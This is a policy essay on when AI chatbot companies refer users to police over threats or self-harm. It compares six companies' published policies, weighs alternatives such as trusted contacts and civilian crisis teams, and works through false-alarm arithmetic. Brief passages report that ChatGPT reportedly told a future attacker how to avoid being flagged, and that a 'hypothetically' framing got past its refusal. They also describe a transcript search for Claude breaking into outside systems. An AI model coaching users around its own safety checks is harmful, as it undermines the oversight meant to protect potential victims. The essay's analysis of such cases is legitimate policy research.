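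That connection also helps with a furious user who names a colleague and owns a gun for hunting. Nothing shows that the user is preparing to use the gun against the colleague, so the exception does not apply. A further message about taking the gun to work tomorrow would probably change that.

Even people who want strict conditions may disagree about whether to report a user who has bought a gun for an attack but given no date or target. The New York University framework reserves referral for threats that are specific and imminent, and this one seems to be neither. US law could also limit reporting. If the emergency disclosure exception applies to chatbots, a company reporting an undated plan would have to honestly believe that disclosure could not wait.

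The criteria would have allowed some of the referrals that have reached the news. The Florida man who was stalking his former girlfriend allegedly wrote messages that included a target, weapons and a deadline. The criteria would very likely have let OpenAI report him, so even though his is the best example in favor of reporting sooner, it is a weak argument for a lower threshold.

Even under strict conditions, a company may report a user who is joking, if the joke is detailed enough. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) describes a Claude user in San Francisco who claimed in August 2026 to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told the police and banned his account. The man told a local news site that he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him. If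 he was joking, he was wrongly reported, even though his message included a target, a weapon and a purchase. Cheon and colleagues want a reviewer to confirm that an attack is realistic, but a reviewer can't tell from a chat whether the rifle exists, so their criteria protect people who joke or lie in detail much less than people who are vague.

### What six companies have published

In October 2026 Cheon and colleagues collected privacy policies, terms of use, safety notices and documents about government requests from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. They analysed 27 of these documents. Three of the researchers independently judged each company on eight points: the six criteria from severity to minimal information, notice before a referral, and notice after one. This made 48 judgements. They left out later use because it is a matter for the state. They read each company's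 documents together, so a condition that appeared in any of them counted in the company's favour.

All three agreed on 41 of the 48 judgements (85%) and split two to one on the other seven. This shows that they applied their guidelines fairly consistently, but because they wrote those guidelines themselves, it doesn't show that outsiders would read the documents the same way. They disagreed most about minimal information, where they were unanimous for only three of the six companies.

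OpenAI did best, as the only company to tell users that a person decides whether to refer a case, and the only one to limit referrals to imminent risks and keep self-harm cases from the police. Meta, Google and xAI told users that people may read their conversations but did not connect this to referral. Anthropic could share data to prevent serious harm to people or property, and in its consumer terms it reserved the right to report users "at our sole discretion". Only Microsoft promised to limit what it hands over, in a company-wide question-and-answer page that may not cover its chatbot, Copilot.

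These findings are about documents. Users can rely only on what a company has promised, though it may behave better than its documents require. For example, Anthropic's staff reviewed the messages in the Florida case, although the company does not promise such a review in its policies.

No company required an identifiable target, stated which facts decide a referral, or promised to tell the user afterwards. Yet every company except xAI promises to notify users when a government asks for their data. Google and Meta also promise to give notice after an emergency, once the reason for withholding it has gone. They could do the same for referrals, since they have already worked out when it is safe to tell someone.

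Companies' transparency reports have a similar gap. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* for July to December 2025 lists two government requests for content, 20 for other account data and no emergency requests. It has no category for cases that Anthropic refers to the police on its own initiative, so even a complete report would not show them.

No company had published separate criteria for users in different countries. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) describes a man in South Korea who threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a conversation with Claude. Anthropic gave his messages and data to the FBI, and the police visited him but found no dangerous materials. He may well have been wrongly reported, though the lack of dangerous materials doesn't prove he was harmless.

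In both this case and the San Francisco one, Anthropic was judging threats against itself. Reviewers may find it hard to be detached about a threat to their own colleagues. The Stored Communications Act lets providers disclose data to protect their own rights or property, but Cheon and colleagues left this exception out of their comparison because it serves the provider's interests.

### Which OpenAI document prevails

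OpenAI's good result depends on how one reads its April notice alongside its US privacy policy. In the notice, OpenAI describes telling the police about imminent and credible risks to others. In the privacy policy, which it updated later, on 10 September 2026, it keeps a much broader right to share personal data with governments, for purposes that include protecting its own property and responding to violations of its terms. OpenAI has not told users which document governs referrals.

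Cheon and colleagues decided that a document specifically about referral should take precedence over a general one. On that reading, OpenAI has limited referrals to imminent violence. If the general policy took precedence instead, no company would have set that limit, and OpenAI would get credit only for disclosing human review, its procedure and its exclusion of self-harm.

The researchers started with the other reading, and all three judged that OpenAI had not narrowed its referrals. They then adopted the rule about specific documents and judged the affected points again, and all three found that it had. Since they agreed unanimously under both readings, their agreement can't show which one is right.

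The safety notice seems the better guide, since OpenAI wrote it specifically to explain this practice. But OpenAI did not add the same limit to its privacy policy when it updated that policy. It could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the privacy policy that makes referrals subject to the safety notice. Until it does, a careful user would assume that the broader privacy policy applies.

### Private decisions and unknown error rates

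Christakis (2026) also objects mainly to the secrecy in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, a study of how chatbot conversations leave the user's control. Christakis argues that companies decide on referrals largely in private and on a large scale, under an emergency rule built for email and messaging. They now apply that rule to unusually intimate material that is hard to interpret, and automated classifiers make the first judgement. The public knows almost nothing about the criteria, volumes or error rates.

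OpenAI has since started to disclose how many referrals it makes, publishing a count of more than 200 for one quarter. An error rate would be more useful to someone worried about being wrongly reported, but a company can calculate one only if it learns what the police found.

Christakis also describes a technical way to avoid wrongful reports. In May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which the company cannot read the user's conversation with its AI. A company that can't read a conversation can't report the user for it, even if the user is planning a real attack.

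Civil liberties groups have mostly focused on government demands for data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, argued in December 2025 that the police should get a warrant for chat logs and that companies should publish how many government requests they receive. Neither measure would do much about referrals, because the company initiates them. Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, expects the courts to decide what responsibility companies have to report users, according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026).

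In Canada, the concern is that new legal duties would produce too many reports. Geist (2026) warns that making companies legally responsible for reporting what users write in private would undermine privacy and encourage more surveillance. The government has since proposed Bill C-34, the first federal legislation to put obligations on chatbot companies. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, which the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms carries on its website, points to the bill's unclear obligations and its penalties of up to 3% of global revenue. Together, these give companies good reason to report whenever they are unsure. Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian law professor who supports including AI platforms in legislation, told The Logic that the government would have to define the reporting threshold very narrowly.

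Lawsuits add to the pressure. CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026) counts 38 lawsuits against OpenAI in a US federal court over Tumbler Ridge. Conditions that a company sets for itself may not withstand this pressure well, because the company can rewrite them. OpenAI described its more flexible criteria to the Canadian government two months before they appeared in its notice to users.

### Would published criteria help attackers?

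One objection to publishing the criteria is that attackers would learn what to leave out. A user who knows that mentioning a weapon, a target and a date can trigger a referral might omit them.

Cheon and colleagues respond that companies should publish the factors that decide a referral but can keep the detection algorithm secret. They point out that OpenAI and Meta already describe which conversations can lead to an alert to a parent or trusted contact, and who reviews them, so companies can be specific when they want to be. California's rules on when a therapist may break confidentiality are also public, even though a patient could read them and keep quiet.

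An attacker can guess without a policy document that a date and a victim's name will attract attention. In the Tumbler Ridge case, ChatGPT reportedly told the user why OpenAI had flagged her and how to avoid it. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with an attack also has to describe some of it. Publishing what reviewers discount would help attackers more. If a company announced that it ignored violence labelled as fiction, attackers would use the label. The company could reasonably publish the facts that count towards a referral without disclosing how it tests a claim that something is fiction.

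Publication might also make harmless users more willing to talk, though the evidence for this is thin. Cheon and colleagues cite research finding that after Edward Snowden revealed US government surveillance in 2013, people viewed privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles less often and searched less for terms they thought might attract the government's attention. From this, they infer that uncertainty about referral could silence people who need help. But those people had just learned more about surveillance, so the same evidence could mean that a clear notice about the police would frighten users too. The better argument for publication is that users can't contest a decision without knowing the standard behind it.

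### What strict imminence would miss

Cheon and colleagues admit that a rule requiring harm to be about to happen will miss some real plans. OpenAI's flexible criteria respond to the same problem. The narrow exception lets a reviewer refer a user without knowing a date or target, but only if the conversation shows concrete preparations. OpenAI's reviewers can refer a user without any stated target, means or timing. Cheon and colleagues worry that this leads companies to refer people for what they might do, when the conversation reveals no plan.

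Their exception might not have covered the first Tumbler Ridge account, since public reports do not mention the user writing about buying a weapon or scouting a location. If she wrote about neither, a company that followed the criteria would have banned her without telling the police, as OpenAI did. Supporters of strict conditions have to accept the risk of missing such cases in return for keeping many harmless people away from the police.

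An imminence rule also depends on quick review. The San Francisco user wrote his messages on a Friday afternoon, and according to Brinsa, Anthropic notified the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. Perhaps nobody read the messages over the weekend, in which case the review would have been too slow for an imminent threat. If staff read them and waited, they were probably applying a looser standard than imminence.

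## The case for sending someone other than the police

A third position concerns who should be told about a worrying conversation, rather than how alarming it must be before anyone is told. Its supporters think most such conversations come from people who need help. They want the company to respond within its own service or bring in someone unarmed, and to call the police only as a last resort.

One reason to alert a relative instead of the police is that a mistake usually leads to an awkward phone call rather than armed officers at the door. A company can therefore act on weaker evidence when it contacts, say, a user's sister. Meta already reasons this way about teenagers who may be suicidal. In *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), it promises to alert the parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous, and accepts that some alerts will be false alarms.

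The other part of the argument is that people who fear the police will stop confiding in anyone, including those who could help them.

### What the chatbot can do by itself

The mildest response is the chatbot's own reply. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold instructions for self-harm, acknowledge the user's feelings and steer them towards help. ChatGPT suggests the 988 crisis line in the US, Samaritans in the UK and a directory of helplines elsewhere. Nobody outside the conversation learns anything, so if the software misreads a novelist, the worst result is a few irritating messages.

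But the replies are not reliable. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges, and that after many messages ChatGPT might give an answer its training should prevent. It has since given ChatGPT short summaries of safety-related context. In OpenAI's own tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in those involving suicide and self-harm. These are relative improvements, so they don't show how many replies were still unsafe.

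An outside test was less encouraging. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, researchers ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to direct the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it.

Google's Gemini shows crisis resources and does not continue the conversation if a prompt very probably concerns suicide or self-harm, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer by Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. They think cutting off a person in crisis may itself be harmful. A phone number is a poor substitute for a safety plan, which a clinician and patient write together and which covers warning signs, people to contact and ways to keep guns or other means of suicide out of reach. The primer also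 cites research on "warm handoffs", in which a provider personally connects a patient to the next source of care. For adolescents with depression and anxiety, these worked significantly better than electronic referrals.

Ending a chat makes more sense when the user wants help with an attack, because it denies them that help, though it does nothing about their anger.

### Suspending the account

When OpenAI decides that a user has committed a bannable offence, it aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal, which is an advantage over a referral.

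However, a ban is weak protection against violence. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account that OpenAI missed. Cheon and colleagues accept that someone preparing an attack may carry on elsewhere after a ban. The company also can no longer monitor a user who moves to another service. For a user who was only in distress, a ban may remove the one place where they were talking about it.

### Crisis lines

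Professionals or volunteers staff crisis lines, usually around the clock, and people can reach them by phone, text or chat. OpenAI tells users that they need not be in immediate danger to get in touch. The user decides whether to call, so suggesting a crisis line to someone who doesn't need one does them no harm. For the same reason, a crisis line cannot help someone who does not want to use it.

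Some crisis lines call the police if staff think a caller is about to attempt suicide, a step known as active rescue. Saltz and Leibowicz note that some people who have been suicidal may avoid helplines because a call could end in a psychiatric hold. Still, the person who makes that decision has training and has talked to the caller, whereas a reviewer at an AI company has only read the user's messages.

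### Telling a friend or a parent

In May 2026, OpenAI began letting adult users name someone it can alert. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the user picks one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained staff then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message, without the chat, saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in.

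A user whom the software has misread is much better off if the alert goes to a contact they chose than if they are referred to the police. They know an alert may be coming, and they can explain themselves to someone who knows them. The contact also knows things a reviewer doesn't, such as how the user normally talks.

The main problem with the feature is that users have to set it up beforehand. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that neither its reporter nor a colleague who opened a new account for the story had ever seen ChatGPT mention it. When asked about it by voice, the chatbot first suggested that the feature might belong to another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, said that people in her focus groups wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking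 clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted that the feature would reach people who had never confided in anyone, since seriously suicidal people often believe they are a burden to others.

Teenagers have less choice about who is alerted. Meta alerts parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if a teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. For now, a person checks every flagged chat first. The alerts started in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. In most homes, an alert to a parent is safer than a police visit, but probably not if a parent is causing the distress.

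OpenAI also has parental alerts, but it is not clear how well they work. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. They received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI objected that linking takes several hours to activate and that the testers had not waited long enough, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). Tom Siegel, who leads the institute, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts.

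Trusted Contact and Meta's alerts cover self-harm. Neither company has described a similar alert to a friend or parent when a user threatens somebody else.

### Does OpenAI still keep self-harm cases from the police?

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. This wording left it free to start referring them later.

The policy still appears to apply to adults. OpenAI did not repeat the exclusion in its April 2026 notice, but Trusted Contact, launched in May, fits the policy because it alerts a private person. A news search found no announcement that OpenAI had reversed the policy for adults.

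Teenagers are an exception. Less than a month after the original statement, Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that OpenAI would try to reach the parents of a suicidal user under 18 and, if it could not, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm. In October 2025 OpenAI confirmed that it might share limited information with "parents or emergency responders". Some adults might also lose the protection of the adult policy, because OpenAI estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, and Altman wrote that it would treat a user as under 18 when in doubt.

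Meta, by contrast, is building a way to contact emergency services if a user of any age seems to be at imminent risk of suicide while talking to Meta AI. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and says it sent more than 19,000 such alerts worldwide in the year before its July 2026 announcement. That is about 52 a day, whereas OpenAI makes a little over two referrals a day for threats to others. The services are too different for a close comparison, but self-harm alerts could easily outnumber referrals over violence. NPR estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If OpenAI reported one in a thousand of them to the authorities, it would send about a thousand alerts a week.

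Meta describes these alerts as a way to help first responders carry out wellness checks, but gives no figures on what the responders found. In many places the responders are police officers. Cheon and colleagues cite the legal scholar Mason Marks, who warned in 2019 that automated prediction of suicide on social media could lead to confrontations with the police and unnecessary hospitalisation. Even clinicians predict suicide poorly. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

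The best argument against the exclusion is that some users really are about to die, and an emergency call may be the only way to get anyone to them in time. Altman accepts this argument in making an exception for teenagers. It seems to apply to adults too, unless they have a stronger right to refuse help. OpenAI seems to think they do, since it appeals to their privacy.

### Civilian crisis teams

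Some cities send health workers instead of police officers to certain emergency calls. The best-known evaluation is a study of Denver's STAR programme by the education researchers Thomas Dee and Jaymes Pyne, *A community response approach to mental health and substance abuse crises reduced crime* (2022). In June 2020, Denver began sending a mental health clinician and a paramedic in a van to these calls. The pilot covered eight of the city's 36 police precincts during weekday working hours and handled 748 calls in its first six months.

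Dee and Pyne compared the change in crime reports in those eight precincts with the change in the rest of the city. This removes the effect of citywide changes, which matters for a study of 2020. Reports of the minor offences the programme targeted, such as trespassing and public disorder, fell by 34% relative to the other precincts. They detected no effect on more serious crime.

Part of the fall in reports is almost automatic, since a clinician is less likely than an officer to record a distressed person as an offender. Dee and Pyne also found fewer reports at times when the van was not running, which suggests that disorder itself fell too. Even the automatic part benefits a harmless person in distress, who avoids a criminal record.

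However, the Denver team took only calls with no sign of weapons, threats or violence. OpenAI's referrals are about threats to others, so the team would refuse nearly all of them. A dispatcher who hears that a man has told ChatGPT he will shoot his boss tonight will send armed officers, even in Denver. The study therefore can't show that civilians could safely replace the police for the referrals companies make now.

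The evidence applies better, though still imperfectly, to the self-harm alerts that Meta is planning, at least when the user has not mentioned a gun. Many of the Denver calls were about someone whom a passer-by could see behaving oddly, while a chatbot user is likely to be behind a closed door and may not know that anyone is coming. Many places have no such team, and a company cannot order a dispatcher to send one. The response also depends on whom the company contacts. In the Florida and Brazilian cases, OpenAI went to the FBI, so both matters started with investigators.

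Civilian teams could also lead to more reporting. A company that knows a clinician will visit may report conversations that it would never have sent to the police. Each visit would be gentler, but more people would have a stranger come to their door because of something they wrote in private.

### Does fear of being reported silence people?

If users expect a confession to bring the police, some may stop confessing. A chatbot then has no chance to talk them down, and a company has no warning of an attack. More reporting could therefore lead to more violence, which would weaken the case for reporting sooner even if preventing violence were the only goal.

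There is little direct evidence on whether knowing about referrals makes chatbot users less willing to seek help. Tran and colleagues found in 2025 that whether users accept having their chatbot conversations shared with third parties depends on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details. A referral to the police is unlikely to meet either condition. Cheon and colleagues, who cite that study, leave the effect on help-seeking to future surveys.

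OpenAI's figures show only that the practice has not silenced everyone. The data behind NPR's estimate of a million users a week came out in autumn 2025, after OpenAI had disclosed its referrals. Many of those users may not have heard about the disclosure, and there is no matching figure from before it. OpenAI holds the conversations, so it could compare the two periods.

The closest research is on patients. *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* (2019), by Julie Richards and colleagues, describes interviews with 26 adults who had attempted suicide within 60 days of reporting no suicidal thoughts on a standard clinic questionnaire. Some said they had not been having such thoughts at the time. Others had hidden them because they feared stigma, an overreaction or a loss of autonomy, including being put in hospital. Interviews with 26 people can't establish how common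 this is. People may also feel safer telling a chatbot than a clinic. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She later died by suicide. Her case can be used to argue for or against reporting. A fear of being reported might have kept her from telling even ChatGPT, but because nobody passed on what she wrote, the people who could have helped her didn't know.

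The finding from Richards and colleagues is a good reason to keep self-harm cases away from the police, but OpenAI's policy of doing so doesn't reassure users who don't know about it. OpenAI could make the policy more useful by repeating it in its current notices.

In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards studied the laws that followed the Tarasoff ruling on therapists' duty to protect potential victims. States adopted different versions of the duty at different times, so he compared changes in their homicide rates. He estimated that laws making it mandatory to warn raised homicides by 5%. He suggested that such laws might lead patients to avoid treatment or keep quiet, and therapists to turn away dangerous patients or avoid asking about violence.

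If this finding is right, a mandatory duty can lead to deaths. But 5% of all homicides is a lot to attribute to a rule about therapy, since most killers probably have no therapist who could have warned anyone. States that passed these laws may also have differed in other ways that affected homicide. A single study like this should make legislators cautious, but the argument needs more evidence.

The result also applies only partly to AI companies. Edwards found the effect for mandatory duties, whereas US law lets AI companies decide whether to report a threat. His study is therefore more relevant to proposals for a legal duty than to OpenAI's current practice. Therapy can also make a patient less violent, and patients who are driven away lose that benefit. Nobody has shown that talking to a general-purpose chatbot has a similar benefit. But one mechanism he suggests is that nervous therapists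 change the subject, and a company that is liable for what it knows might similarly train its chatbot to shut down any talk of violence.

Studies of Wikipedia views and web searches after the Snowden disclosures are less directly relevant. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics and found an immediate drop, followed by a lasting change in the trend. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker examined Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to cause trouble with the US government, and found that searches fell for terms with high ratings.

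Both studies measured what people did, which is better than asking them what they would do. They show that ordinary people change their behaviour when they think the state is watching. But the effect may be weaker among people desperate enough to write to a chatbot whatever the risk, since someone who avoids reading about a terrorist group gives up only some information. The disclosures also concerned mass surveillance by a government and were front-page news around the world, whereas company referrals have had much less attention.

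The studies make it likely that fear of being reported silences some people. They do not show how many, or whether this does more harm than referrals prevent. The evidence is strongest for suicidal users, but OpenAI's policy is already not to report suicidal adults to the police. The evidence is much weaker for people who are thinking about hurting someone else.

### When an unarmed response is not enough

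Supporters of police referral reply that these alternatives work for people who want help, and that someone planning an attack usually does not.

A family contact may be the intended victim. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's mother, for example, was one of the people killed. An alert might have saved her life if it had led her to remove the guns or leave, but a company has no way to tell whether an alert is more likely to protect a contact or endanger them. A controlling man might also name his girlfriend as his trusted contact, and the company would then be telling the person in danger to check on him.

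Trusted Contact also warns the user before it alerts anyone else. This is considerate towards someone who is suicidal, but it would give an attacker time to act or delete evidence. To extend the feature to threats against others, OpenAI would have to remove the warning, which is part of what makes the feature fair to users.

A crisis line or a ban cannot stop a determined attacker. If a user has a gun and names someone they will shoot tonight, the company has little choice but to tell the police. Most supporters of unarmed responses would agree, since they see the police as a last resort. They and the supporters of earlier reporting disagree about users who are furious and frightening but have shown no sign of preparing an attack. A friend or counsellor could help such a user, but no service yet exists to bring one in.

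A company that calls the police can still influence who responds. If it says that the user seems confused or suicidal, and whether they have mentioned a weapon, a dispatcher in a city with a crisis team can consider sending a clinician with the officers. If the company sends only the excerpt containing the threat, the dispatcher has no reason to do so.

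## How often a report would be wrong

People who want companies to call the police sooner and people who want them to call a friend or a clinician instead both assume something about how often a company would be wrong. OpenAI has published how many referrals it made but not what the police found. An estimate therefore has to come from arithmetic and from the measured errors of similar systems, such as software that monitors school accounts.

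### Why rare events produce false alarms

Very few chatbot users are about to attack anyone. When the share of users who are (the base rate) is very low, even an accurate detector flags mostly harmless people, because there are so many more of them.

A hypothetical chatbot has 1.2 billion users, and one in a million of them, or 1,200 people, is planning an attack. Software flags 90% of these people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which would be very good performance for a program that has to infer intentions from text. It flags 1,080 dangerous people and about 1.2 million harmless ones. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people it flags are dangerous.

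Staff then read the flagged conversations. If they refer 90% of the dangerous users and mistakenly refer only 0.1% of the harmless ones, the police receive 972 correct referrals and about 1,200 false ones. The positive predictive value, the share of referred people who are dangerous, is 972 out of 2,172, or about 45%. More than half of the people referred are harmless, even though the software and the staff each make only one mistake per thousand harmless users.

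Before any screening, the odds that a given user is dangerous are one to a million. The software is 900 times as likely to flag a dangerous user as a harmless one (90% divided by 0.1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 900. A reviewer's decision to refer multiplies them by 900 again. Together, the two steps multiply the odds by 810,000, which leaves a referral slightly more likely to be wrong than right. For a referral to be more likely right than wrong, the evidence has to multiply the odds by more than a million.

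The result depends heavily on some of the invented numbers and hardly at all on others. Each row below changes one of them.

| Change to the example | Dangerous users referred | Harmless users referred | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 972 | 1,200 | 45% |
| One user in 10 million is planning an attack | 97 | 1,200 | 7% |
| One user in 100,000 is planning an attack | 9,720 | 1,200 | 89% |
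| The software catches 99% of attackers | 1,069 | 1,200 | 47% |
| Staff mistakenly refer 1% of harmless users | 972 | 12,000 | 7% |

Catching more attackers barely raises the positive predictive value, the share of reports that are correct. Small changes in how often staff report harmless conversations affect it much more, as does the base rate of attackers, which nobody knows.

One in a million may be too pessimistic, because "danger to others" includes violent partners and stalkers, who are far more common than mass killers. If companies mostly find people like the Florida man who pleaded guilty to stalking his former girlfriend, their referrals could be right most of the time. A company that lowers its threshold for reporting to catch the next school shooter is looking for someone much rarer, so it should expect a larger share of those referrals to be wrong. People who cite Tumbler Ridge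 as a reason to report sooner are asking for this kind of referral.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real two-stage search for a rare event, although the search was for misconduct by the company's models, not by users. It covered roughly 481 million transcripts and looked for cases in which Claude had broken into outside computer systems. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found four incidents, all of which the company already knew about. The 9.2 million were not exactly false positives, because the first scan flagged internet access, not break-ins, but it still left more than two million transcripts to review for every real incident. An earlier, narrower search had used far fewer resources but missed one of the four.

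### Two checks that share their mistakes

The figure of 45% is probably too high, because multiplying by 900 twice is correct only if the software's mistakes and the reviewers' mistakes are independent. The software has already filtered out obviously harmless conversations, such as those about recipes and tax questions. The harmless conversations it flags, such as thriller drafts, revenge fantasies and elaborate jokes, are harder to dismiss than most because they resemble threats, and reviewers will sometimes misjudge them too.

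If reviewers wrongly referred 5% of the harmless conversations in the queue instead of 0.1%, the police would get about 60,000 false referrals alongside the 972 correct ones, and fewer than 2% of the people referred would be dangerous. No company would send that many referrals. Companies would tell their reviewers to be stricter, and the reviewers would then also dismiss some of the 972 correct referrals.

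Software and staff also read the same text, so neither can tell from the conversation whether a user lied about owning a rifle or somebody else was typing. Adding another reviewer doesn't help. Both can also miss the same dangerous user. The word "hypothetically", which reportedly got the Tumbler Ridge attacker past ChatGPT's refusal, might have reassured a human reader too.

The rarity of dangerous users also makes the reviewers' work harder. In the example, someone who reads 100 flagged conversations a day would come across a dangerous user about once every eleven working days, and could easily start dismissing everything. A reviewer who is afraid of missing a killer might instead refer anything doubtful, since the public will hear about a missed attacker but probably not about a harmless user whom officers visited.

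A check with independent errors needs facts from outside the chat, such as whether the user owns a gun or whether the person they named has received threats. The police can look for these facts, as they did in the Florida stalking case, but only by investigating somebody. Even a check that clears a harmless user therefore puts some burden on them.

### What a small number of referrals shows

A company can refer few users to the police and still be wrong about many of those it refers. In the invented example, the company refers about one user in 550,000, and about 45% of those referrals are correct. It could truthfully advertise that it wrongly reports only one user in a million. That figure would matter to someone deciding whether to confide in a chatbot, but a police officer deciding how to approach a house needs to know how often referrals are correct.

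OpenAI's count of more than 200 referrals in a quarter is compatible with almost any accuracy. If 180 of 200 people were dangerous, the positive predictive value was 90%, and if ten were, it was 5%. The count does limit how many people OpenAI can have wrongly reported in those three months, which is in the company's favour. A lower count next year would not necessarily be an improvement, because a company can also reduce its referrals by missing more attackers. To find out whether it had missed any, OpenAI would have to follow up some of the cases its reviewers dismissed, as well as the ones they referred.

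### Alerts from school accounts

Some of the best public figures on false alarms come from schools. Thousands of US school districts use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices. The companies keep their error rates private, but for the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) used a public records request to get data kept by the school district of Lawrence, Kansas.

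Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be nonissues, and more than 200 were false alarms about homework. One former student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". The district later changed the settings to reduce false alerts.

An alert counts as an error here only if a school official dismissed it. This test is lenient because an alert about an unhappy pupil who had no plan to hurt anyone would count as correct, so the share of alerts that involved real danger was probably well below a third. School officials also credit the technology with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, but these would be a small percentage of the alerts even if they all came from the same ten months.

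The Lawrence software also had a much easier task than finding attackers. According to Deepfake Watch, the district wanted it to detect depression, substance abuse, cyberbullying and self-harm as well as credible threats of violence. These problems are common among teenagers, so the base rate was far higher than that of planned attacks among chatbot users. If equally accurate software looked only for planned attacks, a much larger share of its alarms would be false. But a school can tolerate many false alarms if each one leads only to a short talk with a counsellor, whereas an AI company presumably requires stronger evidence before it calls the police. The Lawrence figure is therefore evidence that software misreads private writing very often, but it is not an estimate of how often AI companies' referrals are wrong.

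School monitoring software can also flag fiction. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an earlier investigation by the Associated Press and the Seattle Times, describes a student who was sent to the principal's office after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene. The software, Gaggle, flagged about 10% of the students in her district within a year. At her school, which specialises in the arts, it flagged messages or work from about a quarter of the students. Creative writing may explain part of the difference.

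In the worst cases Lurye found, the police arrived before anyone had considered the context. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates who had teased her about her tan by calling her Mexican. When a friend asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked that they would kill all the Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. Her parents allege in a lawsuit that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and did not let them talk to her until the next day. The court put her under house arrest for eight weeks and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days, and she had to undergo a psychological evaluation.

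Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school should have treated the message as a teachable moment and that the software's purpose is to let adults step in before the police need to. But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring anyone who learns of a threat of mass violence against a school to report it to the police immediately. Such a law discourages schools from taking a second look at a message. In the invented example, the second look removed all but about 1,200 of the 1.2 million false positives.

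Another of Lurye's cases is closer to a chatbot referral because a technology company contacted the authorities itself. A teenage girl joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story, which had an audience, unlike a conversation with a chatbot. Snapchat's software detected the comment, the company told the FBI, and officers arrested her at school within hours, according to her lawyer.

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 psychiatric holds, or about one for every seven alerts. This ratio does not show how often the alerts were right. Florida's Baker Act lets the authorities hold someone to assess them, so a hold does not establish that the child was dangerous.

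### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Online services report far more users over child sexual abuse material than over violence, and some European police forces have counted how many of these reports were useful. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,700 reports in 2024 from NCMEC, the US clearing house. Just under half involved nothing criminal under German law. In Ireland, police confirmed child sexual abuse material in about 20% of the 4,192 reports they received in 2020 and classed about 11% as false positives, according to figures the Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained.

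The Irish error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. It was 11% if only the reports the police classed as false positives count, and 80% if every report without confirmed material does. The gap is wide because most of the reports were neither confirmed material nor clear false positives. The German test differs from both, because a picture can be legal in Germany even though the company's software worked as intended and US law required the report.

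Part of detecting illegal images is easier than judging a threat, because software can check whether a file matches a known image, and the answer doesn't depend on what the user intends to do next. New pictures are harder to judge. Google, for example, reported a father over photographs he had taken for his son's doctor. If half of the reports from such a system involve no crime, software is unlikely to judge violent intent more reliably.

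But companies also have a reason to over-report abuse material that they don't have for threats, because the law penalises them for failing to report apparent cases. OpenAI alone sent about 700 such reports a day in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times its later rate of referrals for violence. It can therefore review each violence referral much more carefully, so the two kinds of report could have very different error rates.

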